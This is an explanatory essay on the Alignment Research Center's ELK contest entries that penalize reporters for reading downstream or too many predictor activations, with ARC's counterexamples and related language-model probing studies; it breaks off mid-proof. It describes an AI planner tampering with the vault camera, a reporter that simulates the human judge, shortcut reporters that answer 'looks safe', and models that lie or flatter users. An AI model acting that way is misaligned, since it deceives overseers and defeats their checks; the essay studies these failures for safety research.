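# The ELK prize category for penalizing reporters that depend on downstream variables

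## The problem ARC set: getting a model to report what it knows

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organization working on the theory of AI alignment, held a contest for ways to train an AI model to report what it knows, including things its human judges cannot see. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) lists some of the winning entries in a category called "Penalize depending on too many parts of the predictor." These entries tried to get honest answers by restricting which of the model's internal values the question-answering part may read.

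ARC calls the underlying problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a diamond in a vault, and the contest used the same story.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so the owner builds an AI system to do it. The system is built around a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences for one whose video should rate well. Much of the system's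 appeal is that nobody needs to understand the actions, so it can stop robberies its owner could not.

The planner chooses actions by how good the resulting footage looks. One sequence of actions keeps the diamond on its pedestal, but another that swaps it for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces a video that looks just as good. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera at once, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

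But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. This is what ARC means by the predictor "knowing" something. ELK is the problem of getting that knowledge out by asking questions, which ARC limited to those with plain answers. Cotra, commenting under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* (2021), gave the example of a robber whose technology is beyond human understanding. Nobody could follow how the theft worked, but anyone can understand that the diamond is gone.

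### Two reporters with the same score

To ask the questions, ARC adds a *reporter*, a second branch of the network that reads the predictor's *activations* (the intermediate values a neural network computes on a given input) and answers in human language. The reporter needs training examples, but people would often give wrong answers in hard cases, so ARC's baseline strategy uses easy ones. In these, a weak AI runs the vault, and people can follow everything it does, including any clumsy attempts at tampering. People answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and the reporter learns to match their answers. ARC hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

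A trained reporter may not report what the predictor knows, because two quite different reporters fit the training examples perfectly. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer.

In one case from ARC's prize results, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera records it and a viewer can tell what happened. If it goes up between two frames, the recording is indistinguishable from that of a night with no robbery.

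| Situation | What the viewer sees | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: no robbery | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| In training: theft behind a slow screen | A screen going up, then the film | No | No |
| After training: theft behind a fast screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it does on the examples. The two reporters have identical losses, so the examples give no basis for choosing between them. If the people who label the examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who entered the contest, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that telling the truth and answering as a judge would answer are the same thing as long as people understand everything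 that is going on, and that this would be the case in any test they might run. He thought it unclear how much the problem would matter in practice, but he worried that experiments would be a poor way of noticing it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses the terms for both reporters to motivate a new training method.

### Two networks of variables

To argue about which reporter would result from training, ARC needed a concrete model of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues assumed it was a *Bayes net*, a set of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. A variable can be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and for the actions, infers probabilities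 for all the others, and uses these to predict the rest of the video. The human judge also has a Bayes net, with different variables.

Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the predictor's variables until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator doesn't use the predictor's variables for points in space. It copies the footage, the actions and the predicted video into the human's net and infers everything else there.

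For a small predictor, looking up an answer is probably less work than simulating a person's reasoning. But the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) told entrants to allow for a human net arbitrarily simpler than the predictor's, and for human concepts that each depend on a sizable fraction of the predictor's variables. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, finding out whether there is a diamond in the room could mean consulting a great many of them, while simulating the human would take no more computation than it would with a smaller predictor. Under those conditions, a training process that favors simple or fast reporters favors the dishonest one, which simulates the human.

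ARC granted that real neural networks are not Bayes nets, but argued that there is no obvious reason for a method that can handle a large, messy network to fail on a tidy one. Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) defends simplified cases in a similar way, adding that he had not seen an alignment scheme that needed complexity to work. This defense is strong for methods meant to be fully general, but weaker for a method that exploits some regularity of trained networks, because ARC can always imagine a Bayes net without that regularity.

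### Why better data was not enough

The natural remedy is better labels, and Christiano and colleagues first tried three ways of getting them. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker would get those examples wrong. But a reporter could match all the labels by imitating a much sharper onlooker, one who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

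AI assistants might then teach people the physics. But ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more computation than the original system, and human-style science, even if automated, might not keep pace with a network that learns whatever predicts well. The boldest proposal was for people to adopt the best-predicting network of variables as their own. That network might have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could no longer label anything except the footage.

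ARC concluded that the training process had to look at how a reporter arrives at its answers as well as at the answers. The tool for this is a *regularizer*, a penalty added to the loss so that training will prefer one of two reporters that answer equally well. For a reporter $r$, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$L(r) = L_{\text{answers}}(r) + \lambda R(r),$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures wrong answers, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets its weight (0.1 in ARC's sample code). With perfect labels the first term is the same for the direct translator $D$ and the human simulator $H$. The direct translator then has the lower total exactly when $R(D) < R(H)$, and everything turns on finding an $R$ for which that is reliably true.

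The formula also shows why ARC could postpone dealing with labeling mistakes. If copying the judges' errors lowers the human simulator's loss by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the direct translator still has the lower total loss if $\lambda\,(R(H) - R(D)) > \varepsilon$. A good regularizer therefore tolerates some labeling errors, and until someone has one, it is hard to say how accurate the labels need to be.

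ARC therefore advised entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and make the loss depend on the model's structure. It allowed that another approach might work, especially some clever way to make gaming the loss computationally hard. A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), supports this advice. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates the evaluator gets the same reward as an honest one. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training would succeed, but ARC wanted a guarantee. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes ARC's current search for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which could help define a better loss function.

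### Builder and breaker

ARC tests ideas by playing a game on paper. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* picks a test case, which is a specific way the predictor and the human judges might work. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the case makes no sense. If the case holds up, ARC drops the strategy and the builder starts again. The argument about the baseline strategy was one round of this game, with the human simulator as the bad reporter.

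The breaker's case must be coherent, meaning it contradicts neither logic nor physics, but the breaker does not have to show that it is likely. The failure must also be unmistakable, so the model must understand the question and have the information to answer it better, yet give an answer that is plainly wrong. A case where a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away qualifies. ARC would not rest a counterexample on someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people could disagree about whether the diamond ever left.

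Requiring coherence does exclude some cases. In his methodology post, Christiano describes a failure story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating it in full physical detail. The story turned out to be incoherent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then revised the story to use a coarser simulation that was still unlike human thinking, and the original difficulty returned.

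Christiano and colleagues rejected strategies over failures that might never happen because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. This strict standard is also quick to apply, because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail usually takes less time than building it and measuring what it does. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable under this standard at perhaps 50%.

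ARC's standard rules out strategies that might work well on real systems, and ARC comes close to saying so in its 2021 report. The report describes what ARC would do if it were given a powerful AI and had hardly any time to prepare. It would train many reporters, using several of the regularizers for which it had just found counterexamples, and distrust any action that even one reporter flagged as tampering. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy can fail, but the strategy may still be worth using.

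### Two names for one idea

The prize category developed from one of those broken regularizers, which the 2021 report calls "penalize depending on 'downstream' variables". *Upstream* values are those the predictor computes earlier, and *downstream* values are those it computes later, ending with the predicted video. The human simulator needs that video, whereas the direct translator can use values computed before it, so a penalty for reading late values should fall on the human simulator.

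ARC's 2022 prize list includes the category "Penalize depending on too many parts of the predictor", which the same post later words as "too many activations". No category on the list has "downstream" in its name. The 2021 rule about downstream variables restricts where in the computation a reporter reads, whereas the 2022 name describes a limit on how much it reads. A reporter that reads a single value at the very end would break the 2021 rule but satisfy a limit on number. ARC nevertheless presents the contest entries as other ways of exploiting the difference it had pointed out in 2021, and the broader label covers several proposals that do not mention upstream and downstream.

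## ARC's original penalty on downstream variables and its counterexample

The predictor computes the video last, after computing where the robber goes, what happens to the camera and whether the diamond moves. Christiano and colleagues therefore found it "pretty suspicious" for a reporter to depend on the video.

In their example, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after the robber has gone. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The human simulator's answer depends on whether the screen rips before the video ends, because a human viewer would say the diamond is gone only after seeing the rip. If the predictor works forward in time, the direct translator can answer a question about time $T$ once the predictor reaches $T$, while the human simulator always has to wait until the predictor reaches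 the end of the video.

### Charging for what the reporter reads

ARC's penalty lets the reporter choose which activations to read and then charges it for the computation needed to produce them. ARC described the penalty in words. In symbols, if $S_r$ is the set of activations that reporter $r$ reads when answering a question, the loss is

$$L(r) = L_{\text{answers}}(r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{pred}}(S_r) + C_{\text{rep}}(r)\big].$$

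Here $C_{\text{pred}}(S_r)$ is the computation the predictor needs to produce those activations, including everything they depend on, and $C_{\text{rep}}(r)$ is the reporter's own computation. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over situations and questions. ARC applies the penalty to each question separately, so a reporter can stop early on one question and read further on another.

Without $C_{\text{rep}}$, a reporter could easily evade the penalty. It could read only the predictor's inputs and random starting values, which add almost nothing to the penalty, and then redo the rest of the predictor's computation itself. It could then reconstruct the whole video and simulate a human watching it with no further penalty. Counting both the predictor's work and the reporter's means that a reporter can't lower its penalty by moving work from the predictor to itself.

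Charging for $C_{\text{rep}}$ alone can favor the human simulator when the predictor is very large. Once the reporter also pays for what it reads, the direct translator $D$ has the lower penalty than the human simulator $H$ when

$$C_{\text{pred}}(S_H) - C_{\text{pred}}(S_D) > C_{\text{rep}}(D) - C_{\text{rep}}(H).$$

The left side is the work the predictor still has to do after it has determined what happens to the diamond. This work can also grow with the size of the predictor, so a bigger predictor no longer automatically favors the human simulator.

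ARC compares the scheme to attaching a question-answering head to a neural network at every layer and preferring heads that branch off early. It also suggests choosing the layer by something like adaptive computation time, in which a network learns how many processing steps to give each input. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out such a penalty, because the theorem covers training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, while this penalty is meant to prefer one of them.

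### The version in ARC's appendix

An appendix to the 2021 report turns the idea into pseudocode. The predictor there is a variational autoencoder, a model that first produces a list of numbers $z$ describing what happens and then generates the video from that list. It draws the numbers in order, and each one depends on those before it:

$$z_i = g_i(z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}, \varepsilon_i, c),$$

where $c$ is the information supplied to the model, such as the earlier footage and the actions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh random number. All the randomness is in the $\varepsilon$'s, which ARC calls noise variables. Given those and $c$, the whole list follows by calculation.

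For its other penalties, ARC gives the reporter $z$ without counting the work of computing it. Here the reporter receives only the noise variables, the question, the earlier footage and the actions, and must recompute anything else it needs. To get $z_{40}$, it generally has to compute the 39 numbers before it. The human simulator has to compute all of $z$ and then generate the video. All the work happens inside the reporter, so the code can penalize both kinds of work by timing the reporter.

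Each training step starts with a recorded episode. A person asks a question about it that they think has an unambiguous answer, the reporter answers, and the person scores the answer, with zero loss for a good one. The code then adds $\lambda$ times the reporter's running time to the loss. ARC notes that a real system would calculate the running time from the architecture and the input instead of using a clock, because training requires a differentiable quantity.

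Two slips make the printed version harder to follow. The text says that the predictor must depend on the noise variables, but it should say the reporter. The timing function also passes $z$ to the reporter, which would give the reporter the values it is supposed to compute.

### Belief before truth

The penalty favors a reporter that stops once its answers would improve too little to justify more computation. If the predictor is enormous, each further variable takes a lot of computation, so it can be worthwhile for the reporter to search extensively for an argument that the answer is already certain. ARC allows any form of argument, including one based on a rough simulation that is less accurate than the predictor but sometimes gives a clear enough result to settle the answer.

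An honest reporter would look for an argument that the diamond is safe. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that stops when it finds an argument that either the diamond is safe or the human will believe it is. As long as people are never fooled in training, this reporter gives the same answers as the honest one, but it can sometimes stop sooner because it has two ways to stop.

Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to produce a video. In a training case, a robber will take the diamond only if the camera won't show the theft. The predictor has computed this by step 30, so the video will show the diamond whatever the robber does. At step 50 it computes that the robber can't open the vault and goes home. In a case after training, it computes at step 20 that a more competent robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and at step 60 that the robber decides to steal the diamond.

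| Reporter | Training case: the diamond is safe | Later case: the robber takes the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Safe" at step 50 | "Stolen" at step 60 |
| Human simulator | "Safe" at step 100 | "Safe" at step 100 |
| Reporter that stops at "safe, or will look safe" | "Safe" at step 30 | "Safe" at step 20 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no other costs, the penalties in the training case are 5 for the direct translator, 10 for the human simulator and 3 for the reporter with the extra stopping rule. The human simulator is penalized more than the direct translator, as ARC intended, but training now prefers the reporter with the extra stopping rule, which is also dishonest. In the later case, that reporter stops 40 steps before the predictor has computed whether there will be a theft.

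Looking for the extra kind of argument also adds $s$ steps to every question. If the shortcut helps on a fraction $p$ of training questions and saves $\Delta$ steps each time, the dishonest reporter takes fewer steps on average when $p\Delta > s$. A larger predictor can increase $\Delta$ without increasing $s$ much, so even a rare shortcut can reduce the average number of steps.

ARC's footnotes describe two things that make the problem worse. First, the reporter can stop once it finds that the human is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone, without showing that the human will believe it is safe. This is enough because the training questions are ones that people think they can answer unambiguously. Second, the tampering could come from the SmartVault's own actions. Its planner searches for plans that get good reports, and tampering might get a good report only if it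 rigs the camera before anything happens to the diamond.

This doesn't make it likely that training would find such a reporter, since the training data would have to contain cases where the shortcut saves time, and the reporter would have to learn to recognize them. But ARC's rules only require the breaker to describe a possible scenario, and this one is coherent. Removing the troublesome cases from the training data would be difficult, because the problem comes from the order in which the predictor works things out, and people can't see that order in the footage.

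### What ARC still hoped to do with it

The dishonest reporter in this counterexample has a useful ability to translate the predictor's variables into human terms, which it needs to find arguments that the diamond really is safe. Its additional stopping rule makes it dishonest. If ARC knew every such rule in advance, it could search for a direct translator that scores well when combined with them, then discard the rules before asking the questions that matter.

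Nobody is likely to know the rules in advance, so ARC proposed using *imitative generalization*, which searches for information that helps a person do a task well instead of training a network to do the task directly. A person with AI assistance would try to answer questions while keeping the penalty as low as possible. Training would search for information that helps them do this, which might include both a translation of the predictor's variables and some misleading shortcuts. The same person would then use that information to give the best answers they could, and would no longer need the shortcuts.

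ARC had doubts about both parts of this plan. It thought it had a less than 50% chance of improving its regularizers enough for a typical bad reporter to contain the knowledge needed for direct translation. Imitative generalization would also have to find shortcuts at least as well as ordinary training does, and putting those shortcuts in a form people can use might take a lot of resources.

The version of the penalty with noise variables is also one of the first penalties ARC would try in an emergency. ARC would combine it with checks that a reporter's answers are consistent across situations, and with training cases that require a lot of computation from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what happened. In its emergency plan, ARC would take an alarm seriously even if only one reporter raised it, because a reporter that fails will most likely say what a human would say. That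 reasoning no longer holds if training rewards any reporter for being alarming or simply for being different.

ARC was much less hopeful about predictors that train smaller models while making a prediction. Such a model could have knowledge that needs a separate reporter. A preference for upstream values might carry over to this inner reporter, but ARC thought this was implausible because finding the inner reporter would take much more computation than using it to answer a question.

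### Where language models carry the truth

ARC's picture of a head at every layer resembles an experiment that researchers already run on language models. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations of one layer, and compare its accuracy across layers. These experiments can show whether trained networks tend to have the ordering that ARC's penalty relies on, and what a reporter might learn if training pushed it toward early layers. They cannot refute the counterexample, because it needs only one possible predictor, and good results on today's models would not give a worst-case guarantee.

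In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes at every layer on the easiest quarter of the Alice prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob prompts.

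They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a true example a higher score than a false one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. To choose a layer, they took the earliest one whose score on familiar questions was close to the best:

$$\text{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \geq 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5).$$

At the chosen layers, the best probing method averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. This closed 75% of the gap between a probe trained to follow Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (0.87). When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the figure was 89%.

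The rule favors early layers, as ARC's penalty does, and the researchers had a similar reason for it. Probes on middle layers usually kept reporting the truth in Bob's contexts, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's wrong answers. Yet the final layer still contained the truth, since a probe trained there on correct labels from Bob's contexts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Depth affected whether a probe picked up the truth or the model's answers when the examples didn't distinguish between them, and a regularizer should influence that choice. However, Bob's errors followed simple rules that the researchers had trained into the models, which is quite different from predicting what a person would conclude from a video.

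EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, also tried to improve the probes themselves, for instance by encouraging the same answer to different wordings of a statement. Averaged over all layers, its best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, against 0.63 for a simple baseline. The group called the project's experiments largely unsuccessful.

More recent papers differ on which layers are best for probing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probes for true and false statements were most accurate in the middle layers of every model it tested. But Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the best depth depends on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes were accurate on simple facts in early to middle layers, but on arithmetic and counting longer lists only in much later layers.

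One of their results is a reason to be wary of preferring early layers. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost every answer backwards, and the problem went away only in the middle layers. A penalty that chose the earliest head with good training answers would have chosen one of these faulty probes. Adding negated sentences to the training data would fix this case, but with ELK nobody knows in advance which examples are missing.

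Good probe results in the middle layers can also be misleading. In Qwen3-1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that probes for correct answers peaked mid-network, but for one group of questions they lost most of their advantage when compared with features of the prompt alone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B still worked on chat prompts. The probe reached 0.92 at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The same paper cautions that truth probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

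The counterexample also depends on when a network computes what someone will believe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used stories about a character with a false belief. Probes on two models with about seven billion parameters could separately read the character's belief and the true state of affairs. One network can therefore contain both signals that ARC's counterexample needs, but this does not show which one it computes first.

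Two studies of false answers address the question of order more directly. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements incorrectly. Probes predicted the model's answer best at around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B, whether the instructions were honest or deceptive, so a model's eventual answer can be readable by about halfway through its layers. But a model that lies on instruction mostly gives the opposite of the truth, so a probe could predict its answer by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the result.

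Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, instead gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. On average, the models' answers agreed with the user 63.7% of the time. The researchers applied Llama 3.1 8B's output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer favored. Without the opinion, a preference for the correct answer grew from about layer 16. With the opinion, a strong preference for the correct answer never formed, and the user's answer was dominant by about layer 19. This doesn't fit a simple story in which the model first settles on the truth and then replaces it with the user's belief. However, the method detects only a preference between answers, so a probe might still have found the truth in those layers.

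A probe may also read information that the model is not yet using. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and could identify the kind perfectly from layer 18. Removing that information at layer 18 hardly changed the output, while the same intervention at layers 22 and 26 disrupted it about 80 times as much. One of ARC's informal signs that a model knows something is that the relevant feature helps cause its good performance, so a reporter that reads early values may rely on one that is easy to read but fails this test.

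## The contest entries and ARC's counterexamples to them

ARC's original penalty increases with the computation a reporter uses, so it favors reporters that can stop early. Several contest entries kept the observation behind it, that an honest reporter and a human simulator need different parts of the predictor, but changed what the reporter was penalized for or what it could access. ARC described four versions but did not say who proposed each one.

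The simplest version penalizes a reporter for the number of variables it reads. A human simulator has to read the predicted video, which may take up many variables, while a direct translator might need only a few about the diamond.

Another version adds a *reconstructor*, a second model that predicts parts of the observations from the same activations the reporter receives. The more accurate its predictions, the larger the reporter's penalty. The diamond's location reveals little about the lighting or about who walks past the camera, so a direct translator should get a small penalty.

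Another approach changes the reporter's architecture so that it must do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the activations. This would make it hard for the reporter to simulate a person who has watched the whole video. The last version gives each reporter a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some of these reporters will be honest.

Many entries mixed these ideas, so ARC organized its counterexamples by how a scheme selects the activations. The reporter can choose them case by case, the designers can fix them in advance, or the choice can be random.

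### Letting the reporter choose

A reporter that chooses which activations to read can use those that contain the relevant information, wherever they are. The counterexample is nearly the same as the one that defeated the original penalty. Predicting what a human will believe may sometimes require fewer activations than determining what is true.

Suppose an honest reporter must read 40 variables, covering the movements of everyone near the vault, to determine whether the diamond is there. On some nights, a single other variable records that the camera will show the diamond throughout. A dishonest reporter could check that variable first and read the 40 only if it doesn't give the answer. If that variable is enough on a fraction $q$ of training nights, the dishonest reporter reads $1 + 40(1-q)$ variables on average, which is fewer than 40 when $q > 1/40$. Like the reporter that defeated the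 original penalty, it answers correctly in training but fails once a thief rigs the camera.

Counting variables is weaker than the original penalty in one respect. To defeat the original penalty, the breaker had to describe a predictor that computes what people will believe before it computes the truth. A count does not depend on this order, because a variable from the last step adds the same penalty as one from the first.

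The reconstructor measures what the activations reveal about the video instead of how many there are. ARC described it only in words, but some information theory shows where it runs into trouble. Let $S_r$ be the activations that reporter $r$ reads, $O$ the observations the reconstructor must predict, and $A$ the correct answer to a training question. With the best possible reconstructor, the penalty can be taken as the mutual information $I(S_r; O)$, which is how much knowing $S_r$ reduces the uncertainty about $O$. A reporter that always answers correctly in training computes $A$ from $S_r$, so $S_r$ must carry at least as much information about the observations as the answer does:

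$$I(S_r; O) \geq I(A; O).$$

Suppose the predictor has an activation that records what a viewer will conclude. In training this is always the correct answer, so a reporter that reads only this activation has the lowest penalty any accurate reporter can have. A direct translator can equal it if another activation records the truth. But if the direct translator has to work out the truth from 40 variables about people's movements, the reconstructor can use them to predict much of the footage, so the direct translator's penalty is higher. The reconstructor therefore works against a simulator that reads the entire video, but not against one that needs only a summary of what the viewer will think. ARC noted that this is technically a different counterexample from the one for counting variables, though it has the same structure.

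The reconstructor avoids a problem that defeated some entries outside this category. Those entries checked the reporter's own activations for signs of human simulation, and ARC replied that a reporter could scramble its workings so that no other model could use them. A reconstructor uses the predictor's activations, which the reporter cannot scramble.

Related entries had a separate model compress the predictor's state before the reporter saw it. The compressed state had to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions while revealing as little as possible about the observations. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates the human, works out which answers the human would consider likely, and stores only those. It discards everything that means nothing to a human, so it compresses better than anything useful for direct translation, but it also copies the human's mistakes.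 ARC was less sure of this counterexample because the most naive compressor would have to enumerate every possible world, and approximations that need less computation exist only in some settings. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate humans in others.

### Choosing the activations in advance

The dishonest reporter in the vault example reads different variables on different nights. Designers could prevent this by limiting the reporter to a small, fixed set of activations for each question. The set would then have to include the variable that provides the shortcut every night, even on nights when it didn't help.

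This could work for some predictors. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. If a predictor simulates the grid cell by cell, the answer to a question about one corner at one moment may depend only on a fixed neighborhood of cells. But a predictor could also track *gliders*, small patterns that travel across the grid. If it keeps them in a list, the entry for a particular glider could be anywhere in that list.

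ARC's counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A claim's position in the list may depend on which other facts the predictor noticed and in what order, or on details so minor that the position is practically random. If the claim about the diamond is equally likely to be in any of a million places and the fixed set covers a thousand of them, the reporter will find it one time in a thousand. Covering nearly all the places would solve this, but it would also give a human simulator all the information it needs. The remaining option is to let the reporter search the list, but then it is again choosing which activations to read.

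Experiments with probes suggest that real networks are less disorderly than this. The probes for the "quirky" language models each read one fixed layer and still recovered much of the truth. However, the thousands of activations in a layer are not a small set, and work by Poulis and colleagues suggests that the right layer depends on the question.

The same counterexample weakened a proposal to test a reporter by using it to edit the predictor. A person questions the reporter, and someone then picks a different answer to one of the questions. The method finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then reruns everything downstream. The person judges whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. The edit is much easier to make correctly if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, which ARC didn't think would be true in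 general. Without that, a reporter could treat a tiny edit to one part of the predictor as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond had moved," and give consistent answers by simulating what a person would say on that assumption.

### Choosing at random

When each reporter is given a random subset of activations, neither the reporter nor the designers choose which activations it uses. Some subsets might contain the activations a direct translator needs but not all those a human simulator needs, so a large enough group of reporters should include some honest ones. ARC objected that a human simulator may depend on far fewer activations than a direct translator. In that case, almost any subset that contains enough for direct translation will also contain enough for human simulation.

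An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a subset keeps each activation independently with probability $p$. Translation needs $d$ particular activations, and simulation needs $h$ others. The chance that a subset permits translation is $p^d$. If this is to be one in $N$, then

$$p = N^{-1/d}, \qquad \Pr(\text{simulation possible}) = p^h = N^{-h/d}.$$

The two sets don't overlap, so a subset that permits translation is as likely as any other to permit human simulation. With $N = 1{,}000$, $d = 500$ and $h = 5$, that probability is about 0.93. Among a thousand reporters, on average one could translate, and it could probably simulate a human too.

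But $N$ is also a choice. The chance that a subset permits translation and rules out simulation is $p^d(1 - p^h)$, which is highest when $p^h = d/(d+h)$. For $d = 500$ and $h = 5$, this means keeping about 99.8% of the activations, compared with 98.6% in the calculation above. About one subset in 273 would then permit only translation. The table varies $h$ with $d$ fixed at 500.

| Activations needed for simulation ($h$) | Chance that a subset permitting translation also permits simulation ($N = 1{,}000$) | Subsets that permit only translation, with the best $p$ |
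|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 1 in 273 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 in 29 |
| 250 | 0.03 | 1 in 7 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 1 in 4 |

ARC's objection is strong when $h$, the number of activations simulation needs, is much smaller than $d$, the number translation needs. It is much weaker as $h$ approaches $d$. When $h$ is small, getting one reporter that can only translate takes roughly $2.7\,d/h$ reporters. Training a few hundred might be practical, but if translation needed a billion times as many activations as simulation, it would take billions. ARC wanted a method that added little to the computation required for the original system.

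The illustration also assumes that dropping any of the $h$ activations makes simulation impossible, which would be false if a reporter could recompute the video from the remaining activations. ARC considered keeping or dropping activations in related groups, and thought this might help somewhat but that the same counterexamples would still apply. If translation needed ten groups and simulation one, at best one subset in 29 would allow translation but not simulation in this model. Grouping also requires knowing which activations belong together, which is difficult when the predictor has no predictable layout.

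Even if one reporter in the group is a direct translator, its training score won't identify it. Picking the reporter that disagrees with the rest is risky, because there are a huge number of ways to alter a human simulator so that it behaves differently in new situations. Picking reporters that agree isn't safe either, since they may all be human simulators. ARC still thought that getting one direct translator into the group would achieve most of what it wanted.

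### Is there a general obstacle?

The problem that a person's beliefs can be easier to determine than the truth also arose outside this category. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers helped a person predict future video. A human simulator does well at this because it has already seen the predicted video and answers as if the world works the way the person expects. It must compute more of the future than an honest reporter, but a penalty for that computation is open to the same counterexample as ARC's original penalty.

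ARC did not conclude that ELK was impossible. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress toward a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard. After the contest, ARC said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed anything like a core obstruction. One of its researchers put the chance of solving the full worst-case problem at perhaps a third. ARC didn't expect to relax its requirements unless it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason the problem couldn't be solved.

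A reader thought this was a mistake because training data generally fits many models, so choosing the right one requires an assumption about how models are structured, and no such assumption can hold for every possible model. An entrant made a similar case by reducing the vault to two facts, one that people can observe and one that only the AI can read. If the training labels depend only on the observable fact, they don't show how the answer should change with the hidden one. The entrant concluded that researchers have to specify what kind of AI they are defending against.

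Another reader replied that this reduction removes what makes ELK potentially solvable. In the original problem, people understand the simple cases, and a method might generalize from them to complicated ones. With only two true-or-false facts, there is nothing to generalize from. The disagreement is about how much regularity one may assume between easy and hard cases. ARC allowed the predictor to be arbitrarily strange but did not allow translation to be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. It could therefore still hope that training a predictor and a translator together would not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

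In 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized the argument about ambiguous training data. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables that includes the agent's decisions and its reward. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in each one. An answer is honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model of the world.

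Their theorem that training may produce a simulator of the evaluator rests on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator rewards answers that match its best guess, which is correct under all the training conditions but wrong under at least one other condition. The second is that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

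The proof compares two reward functions. Let $D$ be the agent's answer, $E$ the evaluator's best guess, and $y^*$ the most probable value given what the agent observes:

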